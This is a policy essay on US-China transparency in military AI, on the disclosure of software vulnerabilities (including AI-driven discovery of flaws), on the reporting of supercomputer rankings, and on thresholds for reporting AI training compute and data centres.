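Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. They had agreed in September to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, and called this one of the trip's main achievements.

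In one interview, Bessent described the agreement in three different ways, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without a human. The first version would cover a drone's decision to fire at a lorry, while the last would let a general order an offensive and leave weapons to choose every target. Bessent did not explain whether an "involved" human has to approve a decision or only watch.

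In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate more about AI safety risks and ensure AI always remains under human control. The article does not mention military decisions and presents the point as Xi's own view, not a joint commitment. His words are compatible with Bessent's account but do not confirm it.

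There appears to be no joint text. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work or announced any means of checking it. The Lima statement was narrower, but both governments put it in writing. Trump and Xi could do the same in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

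### Whether American statements led to the agreements

In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly urged China and Russia to match the commitment on AI in nuclear launch that the United States, Britain and France had made. China did so six months later, in similar words. The earlier statements gave American diplomats a specific request to make, and they could hardly have asked China for a promise that the United States refused to give.

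It is much less certain that the statements changed China's plans. The Communist Party insists on close control of the armed forces, and handing a launch decision to a machine would weaken that control. China also has a declared policy of never using nuclear weapons first, which reduces the need to decide within minutes, although the Pentagon believes China is building the ability to launch on warning of an attack. Xi could therefore agree without giving up much. He did so four months after his government suspended nuclear arms control talks with Washington over weapons sales to Taiwan, which suggests that Beijing found the pledge much easier to accept than limits on its arsenal.

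Russia heard the same appeal but did not make a matching pledge with Washington. The different responses are easier to explain if each government followed its own interests than if the American example was the main cause. When Khrushchev matched Kennedy's halt to atmospheric tests in 1963, he stopped Soviet tests in the atmosphere. Nobody outside the Chinese government can identify a weapon or procedure that changed after the Lima pledge.

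The link to Shenzhen is weaker still. By November 2026 the White House had ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09 as part of a drive to adopt AI faster, so Xi was hardly responding to new American restraint on autonomous weapons. The Lima statement is a more plausible precedent, because Xi had already accepted human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The new AI safety channel had also given both leaders a reason to discuss the subject. For now, the American statements are best seen as having provided wording for agreements that both sides found easy to accept.

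An agreement that requires little of either government can still reassure each that the other sees the danger too. But it gives little protection against a government that comes to fear a surprise attack and decides that automation would be safer.

### Public support when a rival is building

A government also needs political support at home for restraint, and early polls suggested that there was some in the United States. In a 2013 survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, 55 per cent of Americans opposed autonomous weapons. But such polls asked about the weapons without mentioning what other countries might do.

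Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, tested whether that mattered in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016). In two survey experiments, he gave Americans different information about the weapons and the circumstances. They were significantly more willing to support developing the weapons when they learned that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and also more willing when the weapons would protect American troops. Horowitz concluded that opposition depended heavily on context, and was therefore weak evidence for the argument, made by some campaigners for a ban, that the weapons offend the public conscience.

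Public support for unilateral restraint may therefore fall just when a rival's progress makes the policy hardest to maintain. But the experiments measured immediate reactions to short descriptions. A voter who supports developing an autonomous weapon in response to a rival may still want strict testing and a senior review before the military uses it.

In a later study, *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka found that Americans' attitudes depended significantly on whether they believed autonomous weapons made more mistakes than weapons under human control. This supports Horowitz's general point that attitudes can shift, but it does not replicate his result about rivals, because the experiment varied beliefs about the weapon and not the behaviour of another country. The finding also suggests that rigorous testing could make the public more willing to accept these weapons.

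Officials respond to rivals much as Horowitz's respondents did. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that some defence leaders think the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. In his June memorandum, Trump justifies faster adoption partly by accusing competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". Horowitz later ran the Pentagon office that handles requests for review under the 2023 directive.

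### Whether published rules restrain anyone

Critics who favour a ban argue that the directive restrains very little. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the Pentagon twice declined to define "appropriate levels" of human judgement, and that the directive makes it easier to keep developing autonomous weapons as long as officials follow existing law and procedure. The 2023 revision also softened some of the wording. Testing once had to "ensure" that a weapon would work as expected, and now has to provide "sufficient confidence" that it will. An official called the revision "a clarification, not a major change", according to DoD ManTech.

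The American government defends its vague standard by arguing that the right amount of human judgement depends on the weapon and the setting. A ship's crew facing a dozen incoming missiles cannot approve each shot, while a crew choosing targets in a city has the time and the need to check. This is a reasonable argument for a flexible rule, but outsiders cannot tell how officials apply it because the Pentagon does not discuss individual reviews.

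Some evidence suggests that American policy has had practical effects. The June memorandum says that previous administrations slowed AI adoption with "undue bureaucracy", which suggests that their rules were not simply ignored, although it does not single out the directive. Just Security describes the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. In practice, an operator makes the final decision to attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. That limit comes from design and operating rules, so a change of policy could remove it without any visible change to the drone.

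Other critics worry that published limits help an enemy. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) required that a semi-autonomous weapon on a crewless vehicle not choose new targets if it lost contact with its operator. An enemy who read this would know that jamming the radio link could protect any target the operator had not already selected. An enemy who expects a human to approve each attack might also try to act faster than the human can.

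This objection is stronger when the published limit is more specific. The 2023 version no longer contains the sentence about lost contact. It also does not require human approval of each attack, so an enemy cannot count on a delay. The exact rules for each weapon, such as where it may operate and what it may strike, remain secret, so an enemy can learn from the public text that American weapons have some limits, but not those of a particular drone.

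Rivals have not visibly followed the American example on autonomous weapons. According to Ukrainian intelligence, in February 2025 Russia began using the V2U, an attack drone that can find, select and strike targets without contact with an operator. Russia broke no agreement by doing so, because the United States had issued its directive without asking Russia for anything in return. The war is a simpler explanation than American policy, because both sides jam radio links, which makes a drone that can finish its mission alone more valuable. Ukraine, which receives American support, has also made its drones more autonomous. When it attacked Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the targets, but the drones could adjust their course and continue the attack after losing the signal.

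## Disclosing software flaws that intelligence agencies could exploit

When the United States tells a software company about a flaw in its product, the repair protects American computers whatever Russia or China does. It also removes a way for American intelligence agencies to break into foreign computers. By contrast, when the United States limits its own autonomous weapons, Russia can go on building drones that choose their targets.

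A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make a computer do something its owner never intended. Until the maker releases a fix, called a patch, specialists call the flaw a zero-day, after the number of days the maker has known about it. An intelligence agency that finds one can tell the maker, or keep it secret and use it for spying and attack. The choice is awkward because rivals run much of the same software, so a flaw that lets the agency into a ministry's computers in Moscow may also let attackers into a hospital's in Ohio.

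Keeping software flaws secret can cause harm if they leak, as the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, found out in 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published some of the agency's hacking tools. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) note in *Taking Stock* that one of the leaked flaws made the WannaCry worm possible. WannaCry spread around the world that May and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

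### How Washington decides

In 2010 the American government set up a review for such flaws, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. "Equities" is the official word for the interests that different agencies have at stake. The government kept the rules secret for years, and the White House published a charter for the review in November 2017.

An agency that learns of a new flaw unknown to the public must submit it. The NSA handles the paperwork and alerts the other members, which have five working days to say whether they have an interest. If they cannot agree, a board votes. Its ten members are the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the Office of Management and Budget, and the departments of Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Commerce and Energy. The NSA takes part through the Defense Department and the FBI through Justice.

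The charter lists four groups of considerations:

- defence, including how widely people use the product, how likely an attacker is to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch;
- the flaw's value for intelligence, police work and military operations, and whether the agency has another way to get the same result;
- the damage to relations with industry if the government's knowledge came out;
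- the damage to relations with other countries.

It gives them no weights. The board can also choose something between silence and full disclosure, such as restricting how American agencies use the flaw or warning allies in secret. If it keeps a flaw secret, it must reconsider the decision every year.

Some flaws never reach the board. The charter makes exceptions for agreements with partners and for sensitive operations, and the details are classified. A contract can also keep a flaw out of review. In 2016 the FBI paid for a way into a dead gunman's iPhone, then said it could not submit the method for review because it had not bought the technical details.

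Outsiders have very few numbers for judging the process. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it gave no totals and did not say how long it had used the flaws before disclosing them. A law passed in 2019, whose text appears on congress.wiki, requires the government to publish a yearly count of the flaws disclosed and of those known to have patches. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* lists 39 disclosures for fiscal year 2023. Of these, 29 were new submissions and ten were flaws from earlier years that the government had reconsidered, so repeat reviews sometimes change the outcome. The appendix gives the number patched as "unknown" because the intelligence agencies do not collect that figure.

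Zetter explains in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that the number of flaws submitted for review and the number excluded from it go to Congress in a classified report. The public therefore cannot tell whether the 39 disclosed flaws were nearly all of them or a small fraction.

### China's 48-hour rule

By contrast, a Chinese regulation has since September 2021 required companies that supply software and network equipment in China to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them. Researchers may not normally publish a flaw before a patch exists, or give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's maker. The American review instead covers flaws that government agencies find or acquire.

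In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool used worldwide, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the tool. China's industry ministry then suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well.

Evidence suggests, but does not prove, that Chinese spies use the reports. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found in 2023 that the industry ministry shares them with bodies that include the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. In 2022 Microsoft reported that hackers based in China were using more zero-days, and said the new rule was a likely reason. Even before the rule, the security firm Recorded Future had found that a national database run by the Ministry of State Security published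 the most dangerous flaws more slowly than ordinary ones.

Neither Microsoft nor the Atlantic Council publicly traced a flaw from a company's report to a Chinese attack. Chinese hackers could also have used more zero-days because they got better at finding them or bought more. But the security ministry has access to the reports and an obvious motive to exploit them, and a prudent Western government would assume that it uses at least some of what it receives.

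### How often two people find the same flaw

Keeping a flaw secret is safest if nobody else is likely to find it. In 2017, two research teams tried to measure the chance that someone else would find the same flaw, and they got different answers.

For the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) used the private records of a group they called BUSBY, which finds software flaws and builds tools to exploit them. The records covered 207 such tools from 2002 to 2016. Ablon and Bogart checked which of the underlying flaws somebody else had since made public, then calculated the share of the stock that became public over time. They removed flaws from the stock once they were public, as an agency maintaining its stockpile would. The median share was 5.7 per cent over a year and 0.87 per cent over 90 days. Over the whole 14 years, about 40 per cent became public.

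Herr and his co-authors at Harvard counted how often two different parties had reported the same flaw to a software maker. They used public records for three programs and Google's records, some of them internal, for its phone operating system, Android. They looked mainly at flaws that the makers rated high or critical in severity.

| Software | Years | Flaws | Reported more than once | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
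| Chrome (browser) | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android (phones) | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox (browser) | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

For Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of repeat discoveries of the same flaw came within a month of the first report. The low figure for OpenSSL is partly due to poor records. Two teams found OpenSSL's most famous flaw, Heartbleed, within days of each other in 2014, but the project credited only one of them.

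The first version of the Harvard paper had put the rate higher, at 15 to 20 per cent a year according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. Critics then found that many of Chrome's duplicates came from Google's own automatic testing system, or from one person reporting twice. Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, accepted the error. They also withdrew a claim about how many of the NSA's flaws others would find, since nobody outside the government knows what the NSA holds.

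Part of the remaining gap comes from the kind of flaw each team studied. BUSBY's researchers picked flaws they could turn into working tools, and about 60 per cent of those were in closed products, mostly Microsoft's. The Harvard records come from open-source software, whose code anyone can read, and include flaws that might be useless to a spy. Ablon and Bogart also measured how often the public discovered flaws in one private collection, while Herr and colleagues counted cases where any two finders discovered the same flaw. RAND's comparison is closer to the one an agency has to make, but its sample is small and remains secret.

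The disagreement is also smaller than it looks from the headline figures. Ablon and Bogart separately estimated that a flaw in BUSBY's collection stays out of public view for 6.9 years on average. If the risk is the same every year, about 13 per cent of flaws become public each year, very close to the Harvard average. The two RAND figures probably differ because the lifetime estimate excludes flaws whose status was unclear or that were removed when the code was rewritten, while the yearly estimate keeps them in the total. The yearly figure is also a median, so it gives little weight to years with unusually high rates. An official who relies only on the 5.7 per cent figure could easily underestimate the risk.

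A more serious problem with both studies is that they miss discoveries people keep secret. A critique on the blog hboeck points out that RAND could not know how many of BUSBY's flaws other people had found and kept to themselves. The Harvard data leave out flaws found by criminals and foreign spies, who do not report them.

### How long a secret lasts

If the chance that somebody else finds a flaw in any year is r, the chance that it stays private for n years is (1 − r)^n. At RAND's rate of 5.7 per cent a year, the chance of keeping a flaw private for five years is 0.943^5, or about 75 per cent.

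| Yearly rediscovery rate | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (Ablon and Bogart) | 94% | 84% | 75% | 56% |
| 12.7% (Herr and colleagues, all software) | 87% | 67% | 51% | 26% |
| 21.9% (Herr and colleagues, Android) | 78% | 48% | 29% | 8% |
| 50% (invented) | 50% | 13% | 3% | 0.1% |

The formula assumes that the risk of rediscovery never changes. Both studies found that repeat discoveries tend to come early, so a flaw that has already lasted a few years may be less likely to be rediscovered than the table shows.

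Even if the rate for each flaw is low, the chance that someone else finds at least one rises with the size of the stockpile. Herr and Schneier mention an outside estimate that the NSA holds between 50 and 250 flaws. With 50 flaws and RAND's lower rate, the chance that nobody else finds any of them within a year is about 5 per cent.

To decide whether to disclose a flaw, an agency has to compare the value of the intelligence it would gain from the flaw in the next year with the damage an enemy could do, multiplied by the chance that an enemy finds the flaw in that time. If, to use invented numbers, the intelligence is worth 1 and the damage would be 10, the agency should keep the flaw secret when the chance is below 10 per cent and disclose it when the chance is higher. If everyone who rediscovered the flaw were an enemy, the agency should keep it secret under RAND's estimate of the rediscovery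 rate and disclose it under Harvard's.

Many people who find a flaw are honest researchers who report it to the software's maker. Their reports end the flaw's usefulness but harm nobody, which lowers the danger of keeping a flaw secret. Secret discoveries that could not be included in either study raise the danger, as does theft, which is how the Shadow Brokers' flaws became public.

Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* argues that if flaws live long enough and others rarely rediscover them, an honest review board would seldom vote to disclose one. In that case, a low number of disclosures would not prove that the NSA was dominating the board.

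### What changed when AI began finding flaws

The 2017 estimates date from a time when skilled people, with some help from automatic testing, searched a small part of the code in existence. In 2026 AI systems search far more of it. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for Linux, the operating system inside most servers, said that the Linux security list had received two or three reports a week two years earlier (quoted in Willison, 2026). Since the start of 2026 it had received five to ten a day, most of them correct. The list also received duplicate reports from different people every day, which he said had never happened before.

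Other maintainers noticed the same thing. In April, Greg Kroah-Hartman (greg k-h, 2026) wrote that different groups were reporting the same Linux flaw within the few days it takes to fix one. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Bagnall, 2026) quotes Clemens Lang of the software company Red Hat, who saw duplicate reports from independent groups using AI during the embargo, the period in which maintainers keep a flaw quiet while they fix it. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026) reports that the creator of Linux told contributors in May that if they had found a bug with AI, somebody else probably had too. New Linux documentation states that such bugs often surface "on the same day".

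These accounts do not give a new yearly rate, and nobody appears to have published one. They also concern open code that anyone can feed to the same few AI models. Many of the reports are minor. According to the Linux documentation, most of the bugs sent to the security team were ordinary ones that the finders had mislabelled. Mozilla found 271 flaws in Firefox using Anthropic's model Claude Mythos, but Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (2026) notes that only three warranted entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. A spy agency's best flaws may be harder to find than these.

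Still, overlap is likely to increase as teams find more of the flaws in a program. If two teams search independently and each finds 5 per cent of the flaws, about 5 per cent of the flaws found by one team will also have been found by the other. If each finds 60 per cent, the overlap rises to about 60 per cent, and it is probably higher when both use the same tool.

An agency with the best model might find flaws that others cannot, but its lead may be brief. Rob Joyce, who ran the NSA's hacking unit and later released the 2017 charter as White House cybersecurity coordinator, expects adversaries to have abilities like those of Mythos within 18 months (Joyce (2026), in *Mythos, Glasswing and the Vuln-pocalypse*). Aspen Digital judges that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are already approaching closed ones.

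All this makes a long-term stockpile less valuable, because the software's maker may find and repair a flaw with its own AI search, or an enemy may find it and attack first. An agency also loses less by disclosing a flaw, because AI helps it find a replacement sooner. A flaw that stays private for a few months can still serve a planned operation, since BUSBY's researchers needed a median of only 22 days to turn a flaw into a working tool, even before AI could help. A review every month or two would suit flaws found by AI better than the charter's yearly reconsideration.

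Repair is now the weak point, as Aspen Digital finds that AI has sped up the discovery of flaws but fixing them has not kept pace. Joyce worries most about old business programs, industrial controllers and devices that will never receive another update. A patch can make matters worse for their owners, because attackers can learn from it where the flaw was.

### When disclosure pays without a reply

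China has not matched American disclosure. Its 48-hour rule, which came four years after the White House published the charter, means that more flaws are reported to the state. There is no sign that Beijing saw the American process as an example to follow, or that Washington expected it to.

Disclosure can still benefit a country because it can deprive a rival of hacking tools. Suppose an American agency reports 20 flaws, and Chinese hackers secretly hold 5 per cent of them. Once users install the patches, China loses one tool and the United States has fixed 20 flaws in its own systems. If the hackers held half of the flaws, China would lose ten tools. The United States does not need to inspect anything or know which flaws China had. A government that relies more heavily on networked computers than its rival gains more from each fix.

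The United States also loses access to any targets that ran the same software. Disclosure can expose past operations if a victim checks its old records for signs that somebody used the flaw. These losses may be worth accepting to fix a flaw in a popular browser or phone, but they are much harder to justify for a product that only a rival's military uses, because a patch would protect the rival and almost nobody else.

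If the product's maker does business in China, the Chinese rule may require it to report the flaw to the industry ministry within two days, long before most of its customers have a patch. An American agency that warned such a company could end up giving Chinese intelligence a flaw it did not know about.

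## Reporting on supercomputers and AI data centres

Reporting a software flaw helps a country repair its own systems, but any benefit from publishing a supercomputer's speed or a data centre's address depends on how others react. A rival may relax, build faster or look for a way to attack.

### China's disappearance from the Top500

The best-known public record of large computers is the Top500, a ranking that a small group of specialists has published twice a year since 1993. Owners take part voluntarily. South China Morning Post's *No sign of China’s new supercomputers among world’s Top500* explains that a machine's owner runs a standard test called Linpack, which measures how fast the machine solves a huge set of equations, and submits the result. Some of the listed machines have obvious military uses. El Capitan, at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, simulates nuclear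 explosions for the American weapons programme, and the ranking lists its speed publicly.

In November 2019 China had more than 220 of the 500 systems on the TOP500 list, the most of any country. In November 2026 it had 18 and the United States had 163, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). China kept building supercomputers during this period. It completed prototypes of three exascale computers, which can perform at least a billion billion calculations a second (one exaflop), but did not submit them to the list. Outsiders learned about two of them, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, from scientific papers entered for the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for large-scale computing.

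China also publishes its own ranking, but it leaves out the machines that would interest a rival most. The combined speed of the 100 listed computers rose only from 1.398 to 1.406 exaflops between 2023 and 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *China releases Top 100 supercomputer list for 2024*. A single exascale machine would have raised the total far more.

Accounts differ on when the withdrawal began. insideHPC (2025) dates it to 2017, when a Chinese machine still led the list. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* puts it at about 2021. The later date fits better because Chinese companies were still submitting many ordinary systems in 2019.

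### How far American sanctions explain it

Chinese centres had good reason to associate publicity with US export restrictions. In February 2015, while China's Tianhe-2 was first on the TOP500 list, the US Commerce Department added the university that built it and three supercomputing centres to the Entity List, a blacklist of organisations that American suppliers need a licence to sell to. The department said it believed that the university and the centres were using Tianhe machines for work on nuclear explosives. It added Sugon, a leading Chinese supercomputer maker, in 2019, and four more national centres, including the one in Shenzhen, in April 2021.

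People close to the work gave the same explanation. A Chinese scientist told the South China Morning Post, in *China’s supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*, that centres had halted submissions indefinitely because relations with the United States were worsening. Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the Top500, has said for years that Chinese researchers told him they were not allowed to submit, and that the aim was to avoid American attention.

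This is fairly strong evidence about motive, although the scientist was anonymous and Dongarra was reporting what others had told him. It does not show that the list itself led to the sanctions. The US government could have learned about Tianhe-2 from Chinese press releases, and American intelligence agencies presumably had better sources than a Linpack score. But a Chinese official deciding whether to publish details of the next machine had little to gain except prestige, and could lose access to foreign chips and factories.

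In June 2026 China submitted a new machine, LineShine, to the TOP500 list. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives its speed as 2.198 exaflops, against 1.809 for El Capitan. LineShine is in the Shenzhen centre that the United States had blacklisted five years earlier. Addison Snell, an industry analyst, said he was surprised that China submitted the machine, but not by its speed.

Tom's Hardware suggests that the decision had become less risky, because LineShine uses Chinese-designed processors, which leaves Washington fewer foreign parts to cut off, and its builders reportedly used no public money. Taking first place also let China show publicly that sanctions had failed to stop it. Better relations cannot explain the decision, since the sanctions were still in force.

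*Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), by the political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long, gives a more general account of such choices. A state that reveals a secret military capability may deter or impress a rival, but it gives the rival a chance to develop a counter. Green and Long argue that a state is more likely to reveal a capability if it has other ways of doing the same job and if the rival would find it hard to respond. In the 1980s, for instance, American admirals spoke openly about hunting Soviet missile submarines in a war, while the Navy did not disclose how it tracked them.

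LineShine fits this pattern, though it is a computer rather than a secret weapon. China published its speed, which the United States could do little about. It did not name the company that designed the processor or the factory that made it, which would help American officials write further restrictions. OceanLight and Tianhe-3 have still not appeared.

The return has also been small. ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) identifies one notable Chinese newcomer on the November list, a China Telecom cloud system that uses Chinese chips. American national laboratories submitted their fastest machines throughout China's absence, and there is no sign that their example brought China back. There is also little sign that the openness hurt them. A rival can learn from a Linpack score that El Capitan is fast, which its designers wanted known,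 but the score does not include the weapons codes that run on it.

### Reports that went only to Washington

The Top500 gives little information about AI computing, because it omits most of the large clusters on which American companies train models and because a good Linpack score does not guarantee fast training. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, was the first American attempt to collect such information systematically. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

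The order set three thresholds for reporting:

- a model whose training took more than 10^26 operations;
- a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10^23 operations;
- a cluster in a single data centre, with connections faster than 100 gigabits a second, that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second.

A cluster at the third threshold, running at full speed, would take 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = one million seconds, or about 12 days, to reach the first threshold. Training usually achieves well under half of a chip's theoretical speed, so a month is more realistic. At the time, such a cluster would have required about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, then the standard for training large models.

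Developers above the model thresholds had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, the results of their safety tests, and how they protected their models' weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief would need them to copy a model. Anyone who acquired a cluster above the third threshold had to report its location and total computing power. The order did not require companies to publish any of this. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports but never finalised it, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

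The US government published the list of facts companies had to report, but not the reports themselves. An official in Beijing therefore knew that the US government would be told about a large new cluster, but learned nothing about the cluster itself. The reporting requirement could even have increased suspicion, because a government that uses a defence law to locate its country's computing power might be preparing to use that power for defence.

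The Trump administration later created its own scheme. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that officials finalised the framework in August but had not published it.

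Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit group, sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the text. It also asked for documents identifying the government's "trusted partners" and the legal authority for the scheme. In September the two sides reached an agreement over the documents, but the administration then refused to produce the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of 30 October, the administration withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", for which officials cited, among other exemptions, the one for classified national security information.

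Biden's 2023 order required companies to report and kept their answers confidential, but it published the questions. Trump's framework is voluntary and keeps even the questions secret. Some secrecy is easy to defend, since a detailed test for dangerous hacking skills might help someone build a model that passes it, but this does not justify withholding the whole text. The 2023 order showed that a government can publish its reporting rules and still protect what companies report.

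An American official sees 30 days of early access to an unreleased model as time to look for dangers, but a Chinese official might see it as 30 days in which American intelligence agencies have a tool that nobody else has. Public information would not show which view is right.

Domestic reporting still helps a government prepare for transparency abroad, because it needs to get the information from its own companies before it can share it with a rival. If the United States ever wanted to declare its large AI clusters to China, it would first need a list much like the one Biden's order was meant to produce.

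### Telling a rival where the data centres are

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley goes further in *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI if they later decide they must. Among other measures, Barnett suggests that the United States and China share the locations of their major AI data centres and updates on what their unreleased systems can do. This would help each government judge whether the other was close to something dangerous, and build some of the trust that inspections would later require.

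Barnett wants the sharing to be reciprocal, but one government could still begin alone. Whether it should do so depends on what a rival would learn from each fact and how an attacker could use it.

| Fact | What a rival learns | What it still cannot tell | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Where large training runs could happen | Whether other sites exist | A target for missiles, saboteurs or spies |
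| Power use | Roughly how much equipment is running | Which chips, doing what | An idea of how much harm a power cut would do |
| Chip numbers and types | The most computing the site could do | Who is using it | Hardware and suppliers to examine for weaknesses |
| Use over time | When large experiments start and stop | Their purpose | The moment when an interruption would hurt most |
| Workload | What the site is producing | How somebody may later adapt the model | What is worth stealing |

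Location is the easiest fact to disclose. Barnett notes that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power. These sites need big buildings, new power lines and planning permission, and the research group Epoch AI already keeps a public database of the largest. If the United States published a list of its own sites, Chinese intelligence would learn little that it could not find for itself, and the danger of sabotage would increase little.

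A list of declared sites would not be very reassuring because a rival could doubt that it was complete. Barnett accepts that governments may refuse to include chips in secret military facilities, which are the ones a rival would worry about most. Satellite images, power records and chip suppliers' paperwork could help check for missing sites without inspections of military bases. Smuggled chips would be harder to trace because they leave no formal records.

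A site's power use gives a rough idea of its computing capacity. Suppose a site draws 100 megawatts and each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. The site could then run about 70,000 chips. If each chip performs at most 10^15 operations a second, and training achieves 40 per cent of that, the site could reach 10^26 operations in about 40 days. With chips three times as efficient, it would take about two weeks. An observer who knows only the power supply could easily misjudge the time by a factor of three.

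Electricity use is an unreliable guide to a supercomputer's capacity for AI training, as the two fastest machines on the Top500 show. LineShine draws about 42 megawatts and El Capitan about 30, but on a test that resembles the arithmetic of AI training, El Capitan scored 16.7 exaflops and LineShine 7.9. El Capitan has accelerators, which are chips suited to that kind of arithmetic, and LineShine has none. A count of chips by type would reveal this difference, but it would also show an attacker which products to search for flaws.

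Even an exact count would not show which work is civilian and which is military. Only information about the workload could show that, and it is the most dangerous kind to share. Daley explains that an inspector checking whether a training run stayed below an agreed limit could learn a great deal by accident. Network traffic and patterns of use could reveal how a laboratory organises its experiments, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. A record of breakdowns could show how reliable a country's computing is.

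Engineers hope to avoid this problem with chips that can prove a simple statement, such as "this run stayed below the limit", without revealing anything else. Daley is cautious about this approach because a long series of such statements might still reveal a laboratory's schedule, especially if a rival combines them with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers. The rival can also store the data and analyse them years later with better AI. Hickey is more hopeful about such analysis and suggests using AI models to promote transparency, because they could search large amounts of data for signs of military activity. Daley and Hickey can both be right, since a tool that finds a hidden military project would also find secrets the owner was entitled to keep.

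Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off in arms control. A government acting alone could therefore start by publishing the locations and approximate size of its civilian AI centres, which reveals little because most of this is visible anyway. It has much less reason to publish patterns of use or workloads without getting something in return. It would be wiser to withhold those until there is a deal in which both sides open up and agree beforehand on what inspectors may keep.

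Daley imagines a deal in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance but remain free to carry them out. Both might accept if each feared being surprised more than it valued surprising the other. A country in the lead that expected its small advantage to become permanent would refuse, because early warning would help the other side catch up.

Barnett's second proposal, updates on unreleased capabilities, carries a different risk. Unlike a facility's address, a capability update might show a rival whether it is winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that rivals who discover they are nearly level may cut safety sharply when a small lead could decide the race. Updates are also hard to believe, because foreign experts can test a released model themselves but would have to take the government's word about an unreleased one.

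An attacker may prefer stealing a finished model to destroying the data centre, which would only delay its owner. Barnett points out that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that the weights of the best openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government that publishes data centre locations should therefore avoid saying which centres store its most capable models.

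### What a limit of 10^26 operations would miss

Biden's order and the agreement Daley imagines both use the number of training operations as a warning sign. A large training run leaves evidence before the model is finished, and officials can write the number into a rule without agreeing on what makes a model dangerous.

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A government relying on the 2023 threshold would not have received reports on these models. If Washington had shared such reports with Beijing, Beijing would not have learned about the models from them either.

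Days earlier, David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, had associated leading models with roughly 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He may be right about the largest models, since Anthropic's claim covered only "most". In an online discussion started by backslashN in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the commentator Vladimir Nesov argued that the company's biggest models, such as Fable, could well have exceeded 10^26. Anthropic's figures do include the later stages of training.

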